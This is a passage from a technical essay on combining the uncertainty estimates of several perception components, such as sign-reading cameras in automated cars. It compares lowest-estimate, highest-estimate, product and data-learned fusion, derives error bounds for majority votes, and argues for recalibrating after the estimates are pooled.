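Average calibration leaves out the second condition after the bar, so it is enough only if the other components' estimates add no information about component i's errors. Giving every wrapper the same quality factors helps, but their decision trees may still divide the cases differently. Builders can check this directly by counting a component's errors only among test cases where its estimate was the lowest.

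### When one estimate is better informed

The best-informed estimate can be the higher one, so being better informed is not a general reason to take the lowest. Suppose two wrappers assess the same sign reader. The first ignores the weather and always gives 0.10. The second uses the same information plus a rain sensor, and correctly gives 0.02 in clear weather and 0.18 in rain. The second estimate is the one to use in both kinds of weather, even though it is higher in rain.

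Opportune fusion takes the lowest estimate, so it uses the rain sensor's estimate only when that is lower. It produces a fused estimate of 0.02 in clear weather and 0.10 in rain, where it discards the rain sensor's higher estimate. If half the cases are rainy, the fused estimates average 0.06, although the sign reader is wrong in 10% of cases.

This happens whenever the extra information matters. Call the less informed estimate u₁ and the better informed one u₂. If both are correct for the information they use, then

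E[u₂ | the information behind u₁] = u₁,

where E stands for the average. If the extra information lowers the estimate in some cases, it must raise it in others. Taking the minimum keeps every reduction and cancels every increase, which pulls the average below the true error rate. The lowest estimate is right only in cases where the extra information reduced the uncertainty, and extra information cannot do that every time.

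The defence works better when each component produces its own reading. Suppose an early frame gives a reading with u = 0.05, and a later frame with motion blur gives one with u = 0.30. The system can still use the early reading, and the blurred frame lacks some of the detail in the early one. Taking 0.05 is reasonable here, at least before comparing the two readings.

Comparing the early and later readings can change the estimated probability of error considerably. For a question with two possible answers and independent failures, the probability that the early reading is wrong falls to 0.022 if the later one agrees and rises to 0.11 if it disagrees. If the failures are nested, so that the later reading fails whenever the early one does, disagreement proves the early reading right and agreement raises its probability of error to 0.067. Opportune fusion gives 0.05 in all these cases, which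 is correct only as an average over agreement and disagreement.

### Selecting an answer or voting on it

The lowest uncertainty estimate belongs to one component's output, so a system that takes that estimate should also use that output. Groß and colleagues describe opportune fusion this way, but in their experiment they combine the outputs by majority vote, which can fail more often than the best component.

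In the running example, the vote fails with probability 0.10 if the failures are nested, twice the opportune estimate. The same can happen with independent failures. Suppose one component has u = 0.05 and two others have u = 0.30. On a question with two possible answers, the two weaker components outvote a correct answer from the best one with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0855. Adding the cases in which the best component is wrong and at least one other is wrong too gives

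0.0855 + 0.05 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.111.

The vote is wrong more than twice as often as the best component alone. Opportune fusion still gives 0.05, because adding a component can never raise the minimum, even if it makes the vote worse.

### The minimum in possibility theory

Possibility theory has a minimum rule for sources that may share information, but it applies to a different quantity. A possibility distribution gives each possible answer a plausibility between 0 and 1, where 1 means that nothing counts against it. Several answers can have a plausibility of 1, so the values need not add up to 1. *Idempotent Conjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Destercke and Dubois, 2011) describes the standard rule, which takes the minimum plausibility separately for each answer. The table applies this rule to two cameras reading a speed-limit sign.

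| Speed limit | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

This rule is attractive because it is idempotent, meaning that combining a distribution with an identical copy leaves it unchanged. If camera 2 only repeated camera 1, the minimum would keep the plausibility of 80 at 0.6, while the product would cut it to 0.36 without new evidence. Destercke and Dubois connect this to the principle of least commitment, which is never to assume more than the evidence supports.

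Opportune fusion gives a different result, though. The plausibility that 50 is wrong equals the plausibility of the most plausible alternative, which is 0.6 for camera 1 and 0.5 for camera 2. Opportune fusion takes the lower of these, 0.5, but the combined distribution gives 0.3. The combined figure is lower because it reflects that camera 2 largely rules out 80 and camera 1 largely rules out 30, while opportune fusion uses only each camera's overall figure.

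The possibilistic minimum also shows when the sources conflict. Suppose one camera gives 50 a plausibility of 1 and 80 a plausibility of 0.2, while the other gives them 0.3 and 1. The minimums are then 0.3 for 50 and 0.2 for 80. The higher of these is 0.7 short of full plausibility, and this shortfall measures the conflict. A large shortfall casts doubt on the rule's assumption that both sources are reliable.

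### Denœux's cautious rule

Belief functions are more general than possibility distributions. They divide one unit of belief among sets of answers, such as 0.7 to "50", 0.2 to "50 or 80" and 0.1 to "any sign". The usual way to combine them, Dempster's rule, requires distinct evidence, so that no piece of evidence counts twice. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) proposed a "cautious rule" for evidence that may overlap.

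The cautious rule first breaks each belief function into simple items of evidence, one for each set of answers. An item with weight w gives belief 1 − w to its set and leaves w uncommitted, so a low weight means strong evidence. The rule then takes the lower of the two sources' weights for each set, whereas Dempster's rule multiplies them.

Suppose two components use the same map, which supports 50 with weight 0.5. Their own cameras support 50 with weights 0.2 and 0.4. Each component multiplies its two weights, so they report 0.10 and 0.20. Dempster's rule multiplies these reports to get 0.02, which counts the map twice. If the cameras' evidence is distinct, the correct weight is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. The cautious rule takes the lower report, 0.10, which equals 0.5 × min(0.2, 0.4). This counts the map once, as intended, but ignores the weaker camera.

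The cautious rule does not always give the most cautious result. Denœux derives it as the least committed result within a restricted set, and less committed results may exist outside that set. Some belief functions also have weights above one, which represent reasons not to believe something. Two weights of 1.8 multiply to 3.24, while their minimum is 1.8, so the cautious rule can be more committed than multiplication. Destercke and Dubois tried instead to extend the possibilistic minimum to belief functions by requiring the combined plausibility of each single answer to be the lower of the two original values. They found pairs of belief functions for which no combination meets this requirement, even when the sources do not conflict.

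Denœux tested the cautious rule on simulated data with two classes and ten measurements, nine of which were correlated. Multiplying the weights separated the classes better when the correlation was zero, but taking the minimum worked better when it was 0.5 or 0.9. This supports taking the minimum when evidence overlaps, though the test measured how well the rules separated the classes, not whether they gave calibrated error probabilities.

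Denœux considers both overlap and reliability when choosing a rule. The cautious rule is for sources that are all reliable, much as opportune fusion is for estimates that are never overconfident. If at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which, he recommends rules that keep an answer as a possibility when either source allows it.

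## The case for taking the highest estimate

Worst-case fusion suits the case Denœux describes, in which some sources may be unreliable. In possibility theory, the corresponding rule takes the highest plausibility for each answer. For the two cameras reading a speed-limit sign, this gives 80 a plausibility of 0.6 and 30 a plausibility of 0.5, so the plausibility that 50 is wrong is 0.6. Worst-case fusion also gives 0.6, the higher of the two cameras' overall uncertainty estimates. The two methods always match because the order of taking maximums doesn't affect the result.

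### Unequal consequences

The main argument for taking the highest estimate is that underestimating a risk can kill people, while overestimating it usually only reduces performance. In the car-following example of Groß and colleagues, the required gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. If only friction limits how hard the leader can brake, its braking distance is v²/(2gμ), where v is its speed, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the friction coefficient.

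At 80 km/h, the leader needs 84 metres to stop if μ is 0.3 and 31 metres if μ is 0.8. If a component reports 0.3 when the true value is 0.8, the gap can be 52 metres too short. If the checking unit replaces a correct value of 0.3 with a fallback of 1.0, the gap is 59 metres too long. The errors are similar in size, but the first can cause a collision and the second only takes up road space. The checking unit accepts the wrong value when the uncertainty estimate is too low, and replaces the correct one when the estimate is too high.

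*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes the same kind of fallback for aircraft, but warns that worst-case approximations can make performance unacceptable. Groß and colleagues call worst-case fusion estimates dependable when overestimating uncertainty does no critical harm.

### What the rule needs

The highest estimate is too low only if every estimate is below the true error probability of the fused output, whereas the lowest is too low if any one of them is. Suppose the true probability is 0.10 and each of three wrappers has an independent 5% chance of giving a lower estimate. The lowest estimate is then too low in 14% of cases, and the highest in one case in 8,000.

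The wrappers may well make the same mistake, for example because none of them measures dirt on the sign. If they always make the same mistakes, both rules give estimates that are too low in 5% of cases. Worst-case fusion therefore needs no model of how the components' failures are related, but much of its protection depends on the estimates not all being too low at once.

Worst-case fusion works better than opportune fusion in the earlier example of two wrappers on one sign reader, where only the second has a rain sensor. In rain it gives 0.18, which is correct, while opportune fusion gives 0.10. In clear weather it gives 0.10, but the true figure is 0.02. However, it keeps every increase and discards every reduction, so its estimates average 0.14 when the reader is wrong in 10% of cases.

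Worst-case fusion is also easy to check. The highest estimate is within a limit exactly when every estimate is, so one estimate above the limit is enough to reject the result. An assessor can check each component separately by counting how often it was wrong in test cases where its uncertainty was within the limit. This requires no data on joint failures and no trained model for combining the estimates.

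Adding a component can never lower the highest estimate, so a designer cannot make the system look safer by adding useless components, as they could with naive fusion. But a faulty component that always gives u = 1 would keep the car in its fallback permanently.

### When at least one component is wrong

Even when all the estimates are calibrated, worst-case fusion gives an upper limit on the risk only in some cases. One is a system that uses the output of a single component, chosen at random or by its uncertainty, since no component's u can exceed the highest. The highest u is also an upper limit on the probability that all components are wrong, though the Fréchet bound is tighter.

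For the event that at least one component is wrong, the highest estimate is the smallest possible value:

max(u₁, …, uₙ) ≤ P(at least one wrong) ≤ min(1, Σuᵢ).

The left side holds because at least one component is wrong whenever the least reliable one is wrong. The right side is the union bound. Adding the components' error probabilities counts every case with an error at least once, and counts it more than once if several components fail together. The sum is therefore exact only if no two components ever fail together.

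In the running example, the probability lies between 0.20 and 0.35. For ten frames with u = 0.10 each, it lies between 0.10 and 1, and is 0.65 under independence. A designer who uses the highest estimate for this event assumes the most favourable dependence possible.

The chance that at least one component is wrong matters for false alarms when any one detector can make the car brake. It also matters when a calculation uses several uncertain quantities and an error in any of them is dangerous. For such calculations, Groß and colleagues suggest dividing the acceptable uncertainty among the quantities. If the total may not exceed 0.01, limits of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.004 are safe however the errors depend on one another, by the union bound. Comparing only the highest of the three estimates with 0.01 could let the total reach 0.03.

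### Limits for a majority vote

A majority vote of three components can also be wrong more often than any of its members. Suppose each component errs with probability u. The average number of wrong components per case is then 3u. Each wrong majority uses up at least two component failures, so

2 × P(majority wrong) ≤ 3u, and P(majority wrong) ≤ 3u/2.

The vote reaches this limit if the components always fail exactly two at a time. Suppose u = 0.10 and, in 100 cases, components 1 and 2 are both wrong in five, 1 and 3 in another five, and 2 and 3 in five more, while all three are right in the other 85. Each component is wrong in ten cases, but the vote is wrong in 15, so the highest estimate is a third too low.

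*Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) gives the same example and a general limit. For an odd number n of components with average error probability ū, the majority vote is wrong with probability at most 2ūn/(n + 1). The error reaches this limit when components fail only in groups of (n + 1)/2, the smallest possible majority. With nine components, the limit is 1.8 times the average, and it approaches twice the average as n grows.

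With unequal estimates, a second limit applies. A wrong majority of three must include at least one of the two best components, because only one component lies outside that pair. If a ≤ b ≤ c are the three error probabilities, then

P(majority wrong) ≤ min(a + b, (a + b + c)/2).

In the running example, a + b is 0.15 and half the total is 0.175, so the vote's probability of failure is at most 0.15. It reaches that limit if the worst component fails together with the middle one in 10% of cases, together with the best one in another 5%, and alone in a further 5%. The highest estimate, 0.20, is safe in this example because it is above the limit.

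The highest estimate is an upper limit for the vote's error probability exactly when c ≥ a + b, that is, when the worst component's error probability is at least the sum of the other two. Otherwise half the total is more than c, and some arrangement of failures makes the vote more likely to be wrong than the worst component. Improving the worst component can therefore make the rule unsafe. If its u falls from 0.20 to 0.10 in the running example, the limit for the vote falls only from 0.15 to 0.125, which is more than the new highest estimate.

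The table compares the highest estimate with the upper limits for each event.

| Quantity | Estimates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 | Three estimates of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Upper limit, all three wrong | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Upper limit, majority wrong | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Upper limit, at least one wrong | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Doubling the highest estimate gives a valid upper limit on the error rate of any majority vote of calibrated components. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) extends the factor of two to weighted votes, whose error rate is never more than twice the weighted average of the members' error rates. The limit is a poor guide to how well a vote will perform, and *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) dismisses it as uninformative in practice. It is more useful in a safety argument, because the naive estimate in the running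 example could be 150 times too low for the vote.

### The patterns of success and failure

Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, call the worst arrangement the "pattern of failure" and the best one the "pattern of success". For an odd number n of components that each err with probability u, the two patterns give the limits

1 − 2(1 − u)n/(n + 1) ≤ P(majority wrong) ≤ 2un/(n + 1),

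with zero in place of a negative lower limit and one in place of an upper limit above one.

A smaller experiment shows where these limits come from. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues took three classifiers that each label six of ten objects correctly and listed all 28 ways their errors can coincide. The table shows the two extremes, along with complete overlap and the averages expected under independence.

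| Objects on which … | Pattern of failure | Pattern of success | Complete overlap | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no classifier is wrong | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2.16 |
| exactly one is wrong | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4.32 |
| exactly two are wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.88 |
| all three are wrong | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 |
| the majority is wrong | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3.52 |

Every column contains twelve errors, four for each classifier. In the pattern of failure, the errors all come in pairs, and each pair is just enough to outvote the correct classifier. In the pattern of success, nine errors occur singly and are outvoted, while the other three fall on the same object, where two would have been enough to lose the vote.

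The highest estimate is 0.40 in all 28 arrangements. It is too low in five of them, right in 11 and too high in 12. With 100 objects instead of ten, it is too low in 11,270 of 36,151 arrangements, or 31%. Nobody knows which arrangements are likely in practice, so these proportions are not probabilities.

### How likely the pattern of failure is

One defence of worst-case fusion is that the pattern of failure requires negatively dependent errors, whereas real components tend to fail together. *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors* (Ruta and Gabrys, 2002) calls negatively correlated classifiers "a very unlikely situation" in real problems to explain why the benefits of negative correlation are usually unattainable. That remark concerns the pattern of success, so it does not directly support this defence.

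In the pattern of failure, every pair of components is positively dependent whenever u is below one half. At u = 0.10, any two components fail together in 5% of cases, five times as often as independent components would, and their failures have a correlation of 0.44. In the ten-object experiment, Kuncheva and colleagues measured dependence with Yule's Q, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero under independence. Q was 0.33 for every pair in the pattern of failure and −0.5 for every pair in the pattern of success. Positive correlation between pairs of components therefore does not rule out the pattern of failure, which is unusual in that the third component is right whenever the other two are wrong.

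A better defence compares single failures with double ones. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities that exactly one, two or three components are wrong. The average error probability ū is (a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃)/3, and the majority is wrong with probability a₂ + a₃. Subtracting one from the other gives

P(majority wrong) = ū + (a₂ − a₁)/3.

The vote's error probability is therefore no higher than the components' average, and so no higher than the highest estimate, as long as exactly one failure is at least as likely as exactly two. Independent failures meet this condition if no component's u exceeds one half. When failures overlap fully, the vote's error probability equals the middle estimate, so the highest is also safe. The highest estimate can be too low when failures are correlated but overlap only partly.

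In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for any number of classifiers. They call a group competent if, for every t from 0 to ½, the proportion of wrong classifiers falls between t and ½ at least as often as it falls between ½ and 1 − t. Narrow majorities for the right answer must therefore be at least as common as narrow majorities against it, and this must remain true as wider majorities are included. A competent group's vote never has a higher error rate than its members' average.

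This condition held in almost all tests on image recognition, film reviews, medical and chemical data, and seven language tasks, including tests on deliberately corrupted images. The exceptions were two language tasks, where the violations were small and may have been noise from small test sets. This is good evidence that the pattern of failure is rare across whole datasets, but weaker evidence about single inputs, because an uncertainty estimate applies to particular conditions, and a group of components can be competent overall but not in fog. On very hard inputs, a majority vote can be wrong more often than a single component, even if the components are independent. For a question with two possible answers, three independent components with u = 0.60 give a wrong majority with probability 0.648.

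The highest estimate is also exactly right in one of the extreme examples that Theisen and colleagues construct. Suppose 51 of 101 classifiers are all wrong on the same 2% of inputs and the other 50 are never wrong. The majority vote is then wrong on 2% of inputs, which is almost twice the average error rate of about 1% but equal to the highest individual rate. The vote's error rate can exceed the highest individual rate only if no single component is wrong every time the vote is wrong, so the failing majority has to change from case to case.

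Components that share parts could fail in pairs. If components 1 and 2 use the same camera, 2 and 3 the same model, and 1 and 3 the same training data, then each shared weakness can cause a different pair to fail. Testers can look for this pattern by counting how often exactly one component fails and how often exactly two do, within each set of conditions.

Real groups may also share errors much more widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, although the best model was wrong on 9.5% and all 15 were wrong on 1.6%. Taking the lowest error rate would have seriously underestimated the vote's error rate, which supports using a more cautious rule when a system combines outputs by voting.

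### When the components disagree

The limits above apply before the outputs are compared. Once the components have disagreed, the highest estimate can be far too low, even if the estimates are calibrated and failures are independent. For example, if two components, each with u = 0.01, disagree on a question whose two possible answers are equally common, one of them must be wrong. By symmetry, each is wrong with probability 0.50, but the highest estimate is still 0.01.

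The same can happen in the running example. If the components with u = 0.10 and u = 0.20 outvote the one with u = 0.05, the majority is wrong with probability

(0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.35.

This is well above the worst-case estimate of 0.20 and arises in 5.5% of cases. A system that uses worst-case fusion therefore needs a separate rule for disagreement, such as falling back whenever the outputs differ.

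With that rule, the highest estimate is safe in the running example however the components' errors are related. At worst, all three components are wrong in 5% of cases and all three are right in 75%, so a unanimous answer is wrong with probability at most 0.05/0.80, or 0.0625.

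## The case for learning the combined uncertainty from data

Falling back whenever the outputs differ is safe but discards many usable readings. If ten frames each have u = 0.10 and fail independently, at least one is wrong for 65% of signs, so the car could use its reading for only about a third of them. To use more readings safely, the system needs an estimate of how often the fused output is wrong for each pattern of agreement. None of the three rules can provide that estimate, because they use only the uncertainty estimates and not the outputs.

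Suppose two components each report u = 0.10, but one reads the sign as 50 and the other as 80. If the system has no reason to prefer either reading, it will be wrong at least half the time whichever it chooses. When both read 50, the uncertainty could be as low as 0.0012 if the components fail independently and their errors are spread over ten wrong answers, or as high as 0.10 if they always make the same mistake. Multiplying gives 0.01 in all these cases, and taking the lowest or the highest gives 0.10. *Towards a Unified Uncertainty-Calculus for Environment Perception* (Schleiß, 2025) describes the effect of different sensor fusion methods on risk as an open question, partly because sensors may disagree.

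The number of components also matters. Adding frames with the same u leaves the lowest and highest estimates unchanged but shrinks the product very quickly. How much the combined uncertainty should fall depends on how much the frames have in common, such as rain or dirt on the lens, which cannot be determined from the values of u alone. The alternative is to run the components together on labelled data and count how often the fused output is wrong in each kind of situation.

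### The timeseries-aware wrapper

Groß and colleagues built an uncertainty wrapper that learns the combined uncertainty from data for successive frames from one camera. A buffer temporarily stores the outputs and uncertainties belonging to one sign. When a tracking component detects that the object's location has changed, which may mean that the camera now shows a different sign, the system empties the buffer.

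For each new frame, the classifier reads the sign and a standard wrapper estimates u. Both results go into the buffer. A majority vote over all the outputs in the buffer gives the fused output, and the latest reading decides ties. The wrapper then calculates four features:

- the share of outputs so far that agree with the fused output
- the length of the series so far
- the number of distinct outputs
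- the summed certainty, which adds up 1 − u for the frames that agree with the fused output and counts the others as zero.

The length is included because full agreement means little after one frame and much more after ten. A second decision tree estimates the uncertainty of the fused output from these four features and the quality factors of the current frame.

The table follows an invented series of five frames as a car approaches an 80 km/h sign.

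| Frame | Output | u | Fused output | Share agreeing | Distinct outputs | Summed certainty | Naive fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.70 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.15 | 80 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.70 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.60 | 3 | 2.65 | 0.000045 |

The second frame produces a tie, which the latest reading breaks in favour of 80. The fourth frame contradicts the fused output, yet the naive estimate falls from 0.006 to 0.0009, while opportune fusion stays at 0.10 and worst-case fusion at 0.30. The new features reflect the contradiction, as the share of agreeing outputs falls and the number of distinct outputs rises. If all five frames had read 80 with the same values of u, the three rules would give the same results, but the share would be 1.00 and the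 summed certainty 4.20.

### From the features to a bound

At each step, the tree-building algorithm chooses the question that most reduces the Gini index, which is 2q(1 − q) for a group with error rate q. This is twice the q(1 − q) term in the Brier score, so the chosen question also most reduces unspecificity on the training data.

As with the standard wrapper, the builders then recount the errors on fresh data. Here they have to hold out whole series, because two frames from one approach are so alike that a tree fitted to one would seem more accurate than it is when tested on the other. The training and calibration data may also need different mixtures of weather. In their pedestrian study, Gerber and colleagues varied the weather uniformly for training, which gives the algorithm plenty of bad weather to learn from. For calibration, they drew the weather from ten years of observations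 so that each leaf's error rate would reflect real conditions.

Suppose the fifth frame of the example falls in a leaf for series with a share below 0.7, a summed certainty above 2.5 and no heavy rain. If the leaf holds 200 calibration cases and the fused output was wrong in ten, the observed error rate is 5%. The wrapper gives the exact binomial bound at a confidence level of 0.999, about 0.12, as the uncertainty of the fused output. With 2,000 cases and the same error rate, the bound would be about 0.07. For the same frame, opportune fusion gives 0.05 and worst-case fusion gives 0.30.

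The wrapper can account for frames failing together without a theory of why they do. If errors persist through a series, the leaves for unanimous series will contain many wrong answers, so their bounds will be high. In its first test, the wrapper had a better Brier score than any of the three rules.

### Why calibrated estimates do not combine into a calibrated one

This last step is needed even when the single estimates are well calibrated. Suppose rain and a dirty lens each occur half the time, independently, and a sign reader is wrong in 2% of cases with neither, 10% with one and 18% with both. Two wrappers, both perfectly calibrated, estimate its uncertainty. One measures only rain and gives 0.06 when it is dry and 0.14 when it rains. The other measures only dirt and gives 0.06 for a clean lens and 0.14 for a dirty one.

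| Conditions | True error rate | The two estimates | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of the two | 0.10 | 0.06 and 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

When it rains and the lens is dirty, even the highest uncertainty estimate is too low, because each wrapper accounts for only one of these problems and averages over the other.

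Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one forecast has nonzero weight. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the related result that no mean of calibrated predictions can use all the information in them. In the table, two estimates of 0.06 together imply an error rate of 0.02, but any average of them is 0.06.

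The size of the effect follows from the Brier score. A calibrated estimate u has an average score equal to the average of u(1 − u), since that is the part of the score that remains when u is exactly right. For the equal average ū of two calibrated estimates u₁ and u₂,

average Brier score = E[ū(1 − ū)] − ½E[(u₁ − u₂)²].

The average therefore scores better than expected from its own values, and the gap grows with the disagreement between the estimates. Here the estimates differ by 0.08 in half of all cases, so the gap is ½ × ½ × 0.0064 = 0.0016. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this result to many other scores and finds that the gap is always twice the expected disagreement, measured as the average distance of the forecasts from their mean.

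Forecasters call such an average underconfident because its values are too close to the middle. The term can mislead safety engineers, who use it for estimates that are too high. The average in the table overstates the low risk, but it also understates the high one, which is dangerous.

The remedy is to recalibrate after combining. In this example, counting errors among cases with the same average is enough, and it changes 0.06 to 0.02 and 0.14 to 0.18. Ranjan and Gneiting instead pass the average through an adjustable curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Two parameters set the curve's shape, and the average is unchanged if both equal one. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses this method for two sources of weather forecasts and estimates both parameters and each source's weight from training data.

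### Pooling first and calibrating afterwards

Researchers who combine neural networks give the same advice. They often train several networks for one task and average the probabilities that the networks give to each class. This average responds to disagreement, unlike an average of uncertainties. If two components with u = 0.10 disagree on a question with two possible answers, each answer gets an average probability of 0.50, which is correct. If they agree, the uncertainty stays at 0.10, although the true figure is 0.012 if their failures are independent.

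Temperature scaling can correct this with a single number, τ. It raises each class probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. With τ = 0.5, agreement gives 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.012 and disagreement still gives 0.50, both of which are correct. If the second component copied the first, the right value would be τ = 1. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty after agreement would be 0.060 and the right value would be τ = 0.80. Fitting τ to data from the combined system therefore measures the dependence between components without modeling it explicitly.

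The order of the two steps makes a large difference. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured the average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy.

| Method | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single networks, uncalibrated | 9.8 |
| Average of uncalibrated networks | 5.9 |
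| Single networks, each calibrated | 2.1 |
| Average of calibrated networks | 13.2 |
| Average first, then calibrate | 3.4 |

The uncalibrated networks were overconfident, so averaging their predictions partly corrected the error. This helps explain why averaging was thought to improve calibration. Once the networks were calibrated, averaging raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4% but lowered confidence, so the combined predictions were far less confident than their accuracy warranted. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that poorly calibrated members do little harm if the combined prediction is calibrated afterwards.

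When the networks' average is near the middle, a single temperature cannot distinguish between networks that are all unsure and confident networks that contradict one another. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares these cases to several doctors who cannot make a diagnosis and several who make conflicting ones. Its method fits two numbers to the calibration data. One makes each network more or less confident, and the other enlarges or shrinks the differences between the networks. Unlike a single temperature, this can change which inputs count as most uncertain. On 12 text-classification datasets, five models calibrated this way mostly did better than 50 models with a single temperature. The timeseries-aware wrapper has a similar advantage because its tree can treat a doubtful but unanimous series differently from a contradictory one.

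Some systems still calibrate each component before combining them. *UNCAP* (2025), a method for self-driving cars that exchange information, calibrates each car's confidence in a detected object and then combines the two cars' values with a formula. This is practical for cars that meet by chance and have no shared calibration data. But the combined value is calibrated only if the formula matches how the cars' errors are related, and calibrating each car separately doesn't test that.

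### Data from all the components together

Learned fusion needs labelled cases in which all the components ran at once, so it loses Mobileye's advantage of testing each channel separately. A change to any one component can also make the calibration out of date.

Labelling can take less work than it sounds, because all the frames in a series show the same sign and need only one label. Groß and colleagues had 392 series for calibration, took ten successive frames from each and gave every series 28 different simulated settings of weather, light and lens condition, which produced almost 110,000 cases from 392 signs. The four features also keep the tree manageable, because their number stays the same however many frames there are. However, they don't record which frame disagreed, which would be a serious loss if the components were a good radar and a poor camera.

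However, the large number of cases overstates the amount of independent evidence. The binomial bound assumes that the cases in a leaf are independent, but one sign can supply up to 280 of them, more than the minimum of 200 for a leaf. In principle, a whole leaf could depend on a single sign with an unusually clear or confusing design. Jöckel and colleagues had 2.29 million calibration cases for their medical wrapper, but these were single measurements from only 33 blood samples. If something about a sample affects all its measurements, the number of independent cases is closer to 33 than to two million. Builders could guard against this by requiring a minimum number of different signs or patients in each leaf.

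Methods with fewer parameters need much less data. Rahaman and Thiery fitted a temperature on 50 images from CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, and reduced the calibration gap from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. They had to use images from outside the training set because fitting the temperature on training images did not work. However, a single temperature applies the same correction in rain and in sunshine.

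### When the dependence changes

A learned estimate reflects how the components failed together in the calibration data. Groß and colleagues partly determined this in their data by adding rain, dirt and other defects to the photographs by computer. They kept most defects fixed throughout a series and let only motion blur and artificial backlight change. On a real road, a wiper may clear the lens between two frames, so errors would persist less than in the simulation and the wrapper would overestimate the uncertainty. It would underestimate the uncertainty if real conditions linked the frames more closely than the simulation did.

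Monitoring each component separately will not reveal such a change. Suppose two components with u = 0.10 failed independently during calibration, so the system gives an uncertainty of 0.012 when they agree. If the correlation between their errors later rises to 0.5, the true uncertainty when they agree becomes 0.060, five times as high, while each component still errs in 10% of cases. A scope check that looks only at location or weather could miss the change too.

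Even without labels, the system can measure how often the components disagree, and a drop in that rate is a partial warning of a new shared weakness. In this example, the rate would fall from 18% to 9% for a question with two possible answers. But it would also fall if both components became more accurate, so engineers would need some freshly labelled cases to tell which had happened.

Evidence is mixed on how well recalibration holds up under new conditions. When Rahaman and Thiery added noise to the test images, the average calibrated on clean images had a gap of only 1.65 percentage points, compared with 15.13 without calibration. They also found that overconfidence grew as images became less like the training data, and Heiss and colleagues warn that calibrated networks often remain overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Enlarging the differences between networks helps if they disagree more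 on such inputs, but not if they all make the same mistake. Another response is to keep updating the calibration, as *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) proposes for forecasts like those central banks publish. This works when outcomes soon become known, as with inflation, but a car normally gets no feedback on whether it read a sign correctly.

### Failures too rare to observe

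Very rare joint failures will be missing from any dataset a company can afford. With n independent cases and no errors, the wrapper's upper bound at confidence 0.999 is about 6.9/n. Even if all 110,000 calibration cases fell into one leaf without error, the wrapper could not give an uncertainty below 0.00006. If each sign counted as only one independent case, the lowest possible uncertainty for 392 signs would be about 0.017.

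These limits rule out using learned fusion to demonstrate one failure in 10⁹ hours, but they matter less for deciding when to fall back. A limit of 0.01 requires 688 independent, error-free cases in a leaf, which is a realistic amount of data, whereas a limit of one in a million would require 6.9 million.

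## The case for bounds that hold under any dependence

When engineers do not know how their components fail together, they can consider every joint distribution of failures that fits the available evidence and report the highest error probability among them. This is an upper limit whatever the dependence. The Fréchet bound and the limits for a majority vote are calculated this way, using only the components' individual error probabilities as evidence. A system that votes in the running example would therefore use 0.15 as its upper limit.

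Limits that hold under any dependence don't reduce the need for test data, which is what makes multiplying attractive. If two channels each fail once in 10⁴ hours, the upper limit for both failing is also once in 10⁴ hours. Multiplying gives a figure 10,000 times lower only because it assumes independence. A designer who wants a tighter limit needs evidence about how often the failures coincide.

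### Combining p-values

Statisticians face a similar problem when they combine p-values from several tests of one hypothesis. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the hypothesis were true. When the hypothesis is true, the probability that a valid p-value is ε or less is at most ε, for every ε between 0 and 1.

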